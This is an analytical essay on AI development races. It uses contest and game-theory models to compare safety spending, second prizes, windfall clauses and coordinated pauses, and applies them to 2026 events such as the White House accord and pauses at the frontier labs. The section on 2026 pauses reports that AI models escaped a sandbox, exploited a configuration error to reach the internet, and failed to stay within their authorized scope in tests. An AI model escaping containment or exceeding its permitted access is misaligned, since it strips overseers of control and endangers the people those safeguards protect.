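President Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, Google, Meta and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers: companies monitor their models during training and deployment, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent board committee oversees the results. The accord is voluntary, and according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it does not specify a common auditor or a single testing method.

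CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported in December that the companies had agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of 2026. They also agreed to set minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027, and to aim to have the board committees meet by then. None of these milestones concerns the speed of development.

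In Gan's model, that omission means the accord will not slow the race, because each laboratory still chooses its own research share and gains as much as before from arriving early. The accord could still reduce the risk by increasing safety work. If it led every laboratory to devote 25 percent of its compute to safety instead of 5, the risk would fall from 75 to 54 percent. With a common rule on speed, the same share would bring the risk down to 4 percent. Part of the difference arises because laboratories with more safety knowledge find speed less dangerous and race harder. When safety research becomes more productive without using more compute, the faster race cancels between a quarter and a third of the gain. Writing the four layers into law would not change this, since each company would still choose its speed.

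We can learn little about the audits from these figures. An auditor who finds a serious fault might persuade a board committee to delay an AI model's release for months, and the contest model does not account for that. Still, a company that delayed alone would fall behind its rivals, so its board would have a financial reason to doubt the auditor.

### Second prizes and shared winnings

If a decisive prize is the problem, one response is to reward developers who fall short of it. Naudé and Dimitri (2018) examined this idea in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, using a contest where teams may fail even if they have no rivals. Each team tries to maximize its chance of success without losing money on average, so it spends until it expects to break even.

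Suppose the first AGI is worth 100 to its developer, and a team with no rivals that spends x has a chance of 0.2x/(10 + x) of building it. The team breaks even when it spends 10, which gives it a 10 percent chance of success. Now add a prize of 25 for a lesser but useful system, with a chance of 0.4x/(10 + x). The team now breaks even at 20, and the extra spending that the smaller prize supports raises its chance of building the AGI to 13.3 percent.

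Naudé and Dimitri nevertheless recommend second prizes, partly because they expect more investment to produce better research. Their model has no separate variable for safety, so it doesn't show that the extra research would make the AGI safer. They say in one place that a second prize would bring in more competitors and in another that it might lead to fewer. In the model, only the teams with the highest break-even spending invest, and a second prize can raise or lower a team's position in that order.

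Their other main proposal is a tax on the winner that rises with the danger of its system. In the example without a second prize, a tax of 50 percent or more would stop the team from investing at all. The government would have to judge how dangerous a new kind of system was, and collect the tax from a company that might by then be very powerful.

A second prize adds money to the contest, whereas the windfall clause that Bova and colleagues modelled moves some of the winner's prize to causes the losers also value, so a large prize works more like a share that everyone receives.

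In the earlier example, with M at 100 and D at 25, each developer's effort falls from 22.2 to 16.7 if all three pledge to donate half of the decisive prize. If they pledge all of it, effort falls to 11.1, the level for the market alone. Each then earns 22.2 instead of 19.4, even if it puts no value on the donations, because together the three were spending more on competing for the prize than it was worth.

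Bova and colleagues studied when firms would want to sign a pledge to donate money. Their clause takes effect only if every competitor joins, so no firm gives up money while a rival keeps its own. With two firms in a typical race (μ = 2 and enmity 0.5 in Armstrong and colleagues' model), both gain from pledging everything if they value a donated dollar at about 58 percent or more of a dollar they keep. With five firms, the threshold from their formulas falls to about 33 percent. A pledge is more attractive in more dangerous races.

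Learning who is ahead doesn't usually undo the agreement. A leader whose safety level would otherwise be 0.4 still prefers some version of the clause if it values a donated dollar at 29 cents or more. But a leader far enough ahead to be completely safe without the clause gains nothing from it, so the clause is mainly useful in close races. The clause also assumes that any firm with a windfall risked disaster to get it.

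### Whether a decisive lead is possible

Many of these models simply assume that the first developer could keep its lead. Naudé and Dimitri, following the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, reason that the first AGI could stop others from arising. They add that patents might protect its owner's lead if the AGI could make inventions of its own, but note that others doubt AI will produce truly original ones.

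The industry's objection to slowing down, for which Gan cites Dario Amodei's 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* and the AI Futures Project, is a more limited one about commercial leadership. A company can lose that leadership and win it back, so the objection doesn't by itself imply a decisive prize.

The argument that a lead would last depends on acceleration. In Gan's scenario, AI increasingly speeds up its own development, so a laboratory takes 15 months to get halfway to AI that outdoes human scientists and only three more to finish. A rival three months behind would be at the halfway point when the leader finished. A delay that matters little today would then leave a very large gap in capability. Even if the whole process took 36 months, the second half would take only about four months under the same formulas.

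A sceptic could reply that the rival would still arrive three months later. The prize would be decisive only if the leader used those months to do something lasting, such as blocking its rivals or moving so far ahead that their products became worthless. Acceleration alone doesn't ensure this, because customers could switch to the later model. Gan gives this reason for choosing a contest in which arriving first helps but doesn't settle who leads.

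The record so far is closer to the sceptics' view: Epoch AI counted 17 changes at the top of its capability index in a little over two years. However, people did most AI research during that time, and believers in a decisive lead expect one to appear only once AI does most of it. Forecasts of how long that later period would last vary too widely to settle the matter. The AI Futures Project's median forecasts range from 9 to 18 months, but it gives a one in ten chance of more than 3.6 years in its fastest forecast and more than 15.5 years in its slowest.

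### Why belief in the prize is enough

Developers choose their effort before anyone knows whether a decisive prize exists, so their behaviour depends on what they expect. A developer that cares only about its average payoff and sees a one in ten chance of a prize worth 250 will act as if it were certain of a prize worth 25, so it can race for a prize it thinks is unlikely to exist.

In the example with a market of 100, suppose all three developers expect a prize of 25 that turns out not to exist. Each spends 22.2 and earns a net 11.1 from the market, half what it would have earned without the mistake. The risk from the extra speed is the same as if the prize had been real.

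Now suppose only one developer believes in the decisive prize. It spends 22.6, the other two spend 10.2 each, and total effort is 29 percent higher than if nobody believed. If the prize never appears, the believer earns 20.1, less than the 22.2 it would have earned without the belief. But its higher spending also wins it a larger market share, so it still earns more than its rivals, which earn 18.5 each. Investors comparing the three companies would see little reason to correct the believer's mistake.

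Fear that a rival will win can raise spending as much as the hope of winning does. Suppose no developer would gain anything from the decisive technology, but each expects to lose 25 if a rival gets it first. Winning is then worth 25 more than losing, as before, and each developer again spends 22.2. All three would be better off if the technology were impossible, but each has reason to pursue it as long as it thinks the others might succeed.

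## Competition repeated over successive model generations

AI developers divide the market again with each new generation of models. This repetition can discourage caution, because a developer that loses customers today may have less to spend on its next model. It can also make restraint possible, because developers that expect to compete again can respond to one another's behaviour.

### What a lost share costs later

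Choi and colleagues describe several ways an early lead can reinforce itself. Users' prompts and corrections help a developer improve its next model. A laboratory with better internal models can use them to speed up its research. Customers whose AI agents have learned their habits lose that personalization if they switch. However, the advantage from data may be weak if rivals can get similar data or if extra data soon stops helping.

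Money also carries over between generations, because developers can spend revenue on compute. Suppose two developers each spend the same fraction of their revenue on the next model and have no other funds. Under the ratio formula, the ratio of the leader's market share to its rival's is raised to the power r with each generation. A developer with 60 percent of the market keeps 60 percent if r is 1. If r is 2, its share rises to 69, 84 and 96 percent over the next three generations. If r is 0.5, its share falls to 55 percent and then 52.5 percent.

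Outside investors weaken this effect. Let φ be the fraction of spending that comes from revenue, and suppose investors supply the rest equally to every developer. A small lead then grows if rφ is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), so its next budget doesn't depend only on this year's customers. But investors who prefer to back the leader would act like a higher φ.

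To add up the cost of a lost share, let δ be the discount factor, the value today of a dollar that arrives one generation later. Among equal developers, the total revenue lost is the first generation's loss multiplied by

$$\frac{1}{1-\delta r\varphi}$$

If δ is 0.9 and r is 1, a precaution that costs a developer $1 billion in the first generation costs it $1.8 billion in total when φ is 0.5, and $10 billion when φ is 1.

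A developer also loses more from an accident when it expects future revenue. In the earlier three-developer example with r at 1, each developer accepted a 6.3 percent chance of an accident that would destroy its revenue. Suppose that only the current generation is dangerous, but that an accident would end the developer's business permanently. With δ at 0.9, an accident destroys ten times as much revenue as before. If φ is 0.5, a precaution costs only 1.8 times as much, so each developer accepts a risk of 1.2 percent. If φ is 1, the precaution also costs ten times as much, and the accepted risk is 6.3 percent again. Full carry-over therefore cancels the extra care that future revenue would otherwise encourage.

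These calculations fix each developer's spending rule. If developers instead choose their spending, a laggard's response depends on how old capability combines with new effort. Suppose two developers compete for a market of 100 with r = 1, look only one generation ahead, and start with 15 and 5 units of capability left over from the last model. If new effort adds to the old stock, each wants a total of 25, so the leader spends 10, the laggard spends 20, and they end up level. The leader's only benefit from its old lead is that it spends 10 units less than the laggard.

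If old capability instead multiplies the effect of new effort, the lead lasts, as in the earlier example where a developer with a weight of 3 held 75 percent of the market. Research know-how probably works more like a multiplier, while a developer that is behind can buy more chips or data. A pause in buying chips would then be easier to make up for than a pause in research.

In the 1980s patent-race models that Fudenberg and Koh cite, some laggards leapfrog the leader and others become discouraged. The contest experiments described earlier give little evidence about which outcome is more likely. In the 2020 experiment by Cason and colleagues, every student received a fresh budget each round, so earlier losses could not leave anyone too poor to compete.

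### How patient rivals must be to hold back

Suppose n equal developers face the same share contest in every generation, with r = 1 and a market worth V. Under full competition, each earns V/n² per generation. If none spent anything on effort, they would split the market equally and earn V/n each.

They might sustain this without a contract if each follows a simple rule: spend nothing as long as everybody else does, and return to full competition for good if anybody cheats. A cheat can take the whole market for one generation, because under the ratio formula even a dollar beats zero. After that, it earns V/n² in every generation. Restraint pays if

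$$\frac{V/n}{1-\delta} \;\ge\; V + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\cdot\frac{V}{n^2}, \qquad\text{which means}\qquad \delta \ge \frac{n}{n+1}$$

In an all-pay contest, where the highest spender always takes everything, full competition leaves each developer with an average profit of zero. Replacing the last term with zero gives a threshold of 1 − 1/n. Three developers therefore need a discount factor of at least 0.75 in the share contest but only 0.67 in the all-pay contest. The threat of returning to full competition deters less in the share contest because developers still earn some profit there.

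That comparison holds only if the developers agree to exert no effort at all. The next table shows the discount factor that three developers need to sustain an agreement on low effort in a market of 100. In the share contest, each developer's equilibrium effort is 22.2.

| Agreed effort by each developer | Share contest, r = 1 | All-pay contest |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
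| 5 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| 11.1 | 0.34 | 0.75 |

If all three firms spend 11.1, each earns 22.2. In the share contest, a firm that cheats does best by raising its spending to 24.9, which earns it 27.9. In the all-pay contest, it can earn almost 89 by spending slightly more than 11.1. A share contest therefore makes a moderate slowdown much easier to sustain. Its apparent disadvantage when no one spends anything is an artifact of the ratio formula, under which the first dollar spent wins the whole market.

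Ordinary impatience shouldn't prevent restraint. With a new generation every year and a 10 percent annual discount rate, δ is about 0.91, which is enough to sustain a complete ceasefire among as many as ten developers. The obstacles are the assumptions that the developers are equal, that the market is the same each time, and that everyone sees what everyone else spent before the next round begins. If cheating takes four generations to detect, three developers need a δ of 0.93. If each generation brings a one in four chance that somebody wins a decisive prize and ends the competition, δ falls to about 0.68. A complete ceasefire among three developers would then fail even with immediate detection, though the half-speed agreement would survive.

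Carry-over makes restraint harder, because a cheat would begin the punishment phase with a lead. Luck also makes it harder, because a developer that loses customers can't easily tell whether a rival broke the understanding or just had a good training run, so it may retaliate by mistake. The punishment may also lack credibility, because racing hurts the developers that carry it out and, if accident risk is shared, endangers them as well. They would have good reason to forgive the cheat and start again, and a cheat that expected this would not be deterred.

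People in the AI race game described earlier tended to answer an opponent's unsafe choice with one of their own. But that game had only two players, and each saw the other's choice immediately.

### When stopping is final

Fudenberg and Koh's model removes the threat of returning to competition, because a firm that stops developing can't restart. They reason that rebuilding its teams and infrastructure might be prohibitively expensive. A firm that stops keeps earning from its existing technology, although its rival may reduce those profits by continuing to develop. Only developing the technology, not using it, can cause a disaster, so the danger ends once both firms have stopped.

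In their share-contest example, a firm with technology $x_i$ earns a logit share of a prize that grows as $e^{\beta x_i}$. The disaster rate is $\lambda_0 e^{\kappa x}$, where x is the most advanced technology anyone has built. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither ever goes beyond

$$\frac{1}{\kappa}\log\frac{\beta+\gamma/2}{\lambda_0}$$

The ceiling is the point where the disaster rate rises to equal β + γ/2, the rate of profit growth given earlier. With β at 0.3, λ₀ at 0.2 and κ at 0.4, the formula gives the ceilings in the paper's chart, which are 2.5 × log 1.5, or about 1.0, when γ is 0, and 2.5 × log 4, or about 3.5, when γ is 1. Even with a ceiling, firms that reached it would face a 22 percent chance of disaster along the way in the first case and a 78 percent chance in the second.

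No firm passes the ceiling because each knows that if it stops there, its rival will stop too. The rival would stop without any threat, because continuing alone would add more danger than profit.

There is also a floor, the point where a firm would stop if its rival had never advanced. The floor equals the ceiling when γ is 0. When γ is 1, the floor is about 1.9, and the chance of a disaster before reaching it is 43 percent. Equilibria can lie anywhere between the floor and the ceiling. Either both firms stop together at the ceiling, or one stops early and the other goes further but still stops below the ceiling. In the equilibrium where one firm is designated to stop first, the firms stop together when γ is moderate and separately when it is above about 1.8.

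When detection is slow, the ceiling may not hold, and firms can race forever as described earlier. Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with a simpler example in which the disaster rate is constant. With time measured in years, a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 0.5, its rival's progress reduces it at a rate of 0.25, the disaster rate is 1, and firms discount the future at a rate of 0.1. Racing forever is then worth 1.2 years of current profit to each firm, while stopping together is worth 10. Yet it is still an equilibrium for both firms to race forever if news of a stop takes more than 15 years on average to reach the rival.

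The critical delay is as long as fifteen years because the example is so dangerous. Disaster arrives after one year on average, so a firm gains by stopping even if its rival will probably not notice in time. If the disaster rate is 0.55 per year instead of 1, the critical delay falls to six years. When detection is fast enough, firms still go a little past the ceiling because each would prefer to stop second, but the expected overshoot is at most proportional to the average delay.

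Distrust is a more serious problem. Suppose each firm thinks its rival might be a type that never stops, whatever happens. With the original numbers and an average detection delay of two years, their formulas give three cases:

- If each firm puts the chance that its rival is rational below about 9 percent, both race until disaster in every equilibrium.
- Between 9 and 17 percent, stopping together and racing forever are both equilibria.
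- Above 17 percent, two rational firms are likely to stop. At 50 percent, the chance that they both race forever is at most 4.4 percent.

These thresholds are low, but they describe only how rational firms behave. If each firm really has a 50 percent chance of being the type that never stops, there is a 75 percent chance that at least one of them is, in which case disaster is certain whatever the other firm does.

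Faster detection can make the outcome worse. When firms believe there is about an 8 percent chance that their rival is rational, they can stop together if the average detection delay is longer than about 2.3 years. If the delay is between seven months and 2.3 years, every equilibrium ends in disaster, because a firm would rather keep going until it confirms that its rival has stopped. If the delay is shorter than seven months, a firm that stops first can expect a rational rival to follow quickly enough to make stopping worthwhile again.

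### Releasing early or waiting for a rival

Choi and colleagues study when firms release AI systems rather than how fast they develop them. Two firms can each release a system now or test it first and release it later. Each earns profits in proportion to its market share. If a released system proves unsafe, it causes a catastrophe, and its developer pays for part of the damage and withdraws the system. If a firm releases first and its system proves safe, it keeps more than half of the market when its rival follows, so this model has carry-over too.

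Suppose a safe monopolist earns 1 per period, an unsafe one loses 4.5, and each system has a 20 percent chance of being unsafe. An immediate release then loses 0.1 on average in the first period. Suppose also that testing detects every unsafe system, that the correlation between the two firms' risks is 0.5, and that firms value both periods equally. The formulas then give the following outcomes.

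| First mover's later market share | What the firms do |
|---|---|
| 55% | Both wait |
| 60% | Both wait or both release, depending on what each expects |
| 70% | Both release immediately |

When both release, each earns 0.39 instead of the 0.44 it would earn if both waited, and there is a 28 percent chance that at least one system causes a catastrophe that testing would have prevented. Each firm loses only 0.05 from a race that is much worse for everyone else. In the middle row, each firm releases only because it fears missing out.

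Firms are more likely to race when their technology is similar. If a first mover keeps 65 percent of the market, waiting is still an equilibrium when the two firms' risks are unrelated, but both firms release immediately when the risks have a correlation of 0.5. The correlation makes being first worth more because a firm whose system is safe is more likely to face a safe rival later.

Firms may also wait too long for their own good. Suppose the two systems are certain to be either both safe or both unsafe, tests catch 75 percent of unsafe systems, and a first mover keeps 60 percent of the market. If the chance that the systems are unsafe is 20 percent, both firms release at once. At 22 percent, only one does, and the other waits to see what happens. At 25 percent, neither does, although their combined profits would be higher if at least one did. Choi and colleagues find that when the harm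 to society is large, society is generally better off if neither firm releases in the first period, unless the future counts for much more than the present.

They recommend setting liability so that the firms' joint interests match society's, and then reducing the advantage of moving first. They doubt that governments can do much to reduce that advantage directly, and see this as a reason for rules based on risk assessments.

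### Pauses and promises in 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing the whole industry. In September, Anthropic's chief executive called for slower improvement in capabilities in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), so that work on preventing risks could keep up. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

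*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it. In September, another research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused again. It resumed on October 1, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests.

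Anthropic postponed pre-training, the longest and most expensive stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also began testing a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model for research on more capable successors. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that Amodei called the delay proactive and said no security incident had prompted it.

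None of these pauses is a stop in Fudenberg and Koh's sense, because the companies had resumed or planned to resume, and Fudenberg and Koh leave restarting for future work. Their account of the danger fits better, because OpenAI's models escaped during development, not after release. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra resembles a failed test in the model of Choi and colleagues, where a firm that learns its system is unsafe doesn't release it, whatever its rivals do. A firm can make that decision without showing any restraint toward competitors. Anthropic's delay is stronger evidence of restraint because, by Amodei's account, no failure forced it.

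OpenAI and Anthropic say that caution weakens their market position. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, describes the September pause as a real competitive disadvantage that the company accepted without knowing what standards its rivals were applying. Anthropic told prospective investors that safety measures could slow its capability gains relative to competitors, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the critical newsletter Tech Trenches. The newsletter also quotes Amodei as saying that holding back the model Mythos from February to June probably used up a significant part of a several-month lead.

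A six-week delay is a smaller sacrifice. With the sensitivity Gan assumes, it would lower a laboratory's chance of commercial leadership from 33.3 to 30.9 percent in a contest among three equally matched laboratories. This may overstate the loss, because smaller-scale research at Anthropic continues and will make up for some of the delay, according to UA.News. Anthropic's share price rose on the day of the announcement, but Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors judged the delay. Any loss may also come much later. UA.News' Chinese-language article, *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, cites a Yahoo Finance estimate that the effects of a pause lasting beyond January might appear in the second half of 2027.

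Anthropic's longer-standing commitments depend on its rivals. The version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in February 2026 provides for delaying development until the company can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk, but only while it has a significant lead. In a race that the best model always wins, a developer can delay without losing any of the market as long as it stays ahead. In a share contest, using up a lead reduces the developer's share, but only by a limited amount. If a developer that scores 50 against a rival's 46 gives up its whole lead, its share falls from 52.1 to 50 percent when r is 1, and from 56.2 to 50 percent when r is 3. Two equally capable developers with the same policy would never pause, because neither would have a lead.

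According to a page from Fudan University, Anthropic also proposed that leading laboratories slow down or pause together through a coordination mechanism. This is closer to the rule in the repeated contest, where each developer holds back as long as the others do. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic would never have to keep a pledge that applies only if every rival joins, since at least one rival will never join. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, Tech Trenches believes that one of the rivals is the type that never stops.

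Rivals also can't see each other's restraint. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pre-training or will see the day it starts. OpenAI has proposed tracking how smart models become by their perplexity, a measure of how well they predict the next piece of text. But its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, which makes comparison difficult, according to UA.News. Amodei wants the law to require companies to have outside experts working inside them, which might help, but access doesn't guarantee verification. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that reviewed OpenAI's internal systems, had not confirmed the company's repairs to the weaknesses they found.

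An agreement among competitors to slow down might also be illegal, since UA.News says it could count as cartel conduct and that OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether it would be lawful. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) instead proposed principles for legislation, including a wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a much stronger model to improve its successors. OpenAI called for shared standards so that careful companies don't lose out to faster ones, but UA.News says it didn't explain what would happen to a company that broke them. As of early December, eleven weeks after the first essay, there were no new laws and no real enforcement, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article.

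In a share contest, a joint cut in effort raises every developer's profit, so executives have a financial reason to support a common slowdown. Their support is therefore weak evidence that they fear a disaster. UA.News reports that Reed Albergotti, an editor at the news site Semafor, made a similar point about the November proposals. He said that each new model costs more than the last, so investors could see a clearer path to profit if laboratories raced less. Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which sells chips to the laboratories, disagrees that the industry should slow down. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objects that Amodei's rules would impose costs that large laboratories can absorb and start-ups can't. Safety advocates reply, according to Ya Libnan, that small models are risky too, especially ones that anybody can download and modify.

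Amodei also describes a way for caution to spread without agreements or threats. When recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds this plausible but warns that recruits may exaggerate to please their new employer. He adds that a company could set such an example from second place, so it doesn't need to race for the lead. Competition for staff would turn some hidden safety into visible safety, though only for practices that recruits know about.

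A company's response to a rival's pause would be more informative than its statements about how it would respond. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm past the ceiling stops as soon as it sees its rival stop, while a firm below the ceiling continues. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 two days into OpenAI's September pause. The release isn't conclusive, because the model was already finished and the pause lasted only 11 days, but neither company gave the other's pause as a reason for its own. Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend its delay if its security work hasn't progressed enough by January. A long extension would give rivals a clearer choice between slowing down and taking Anthropic's customers.
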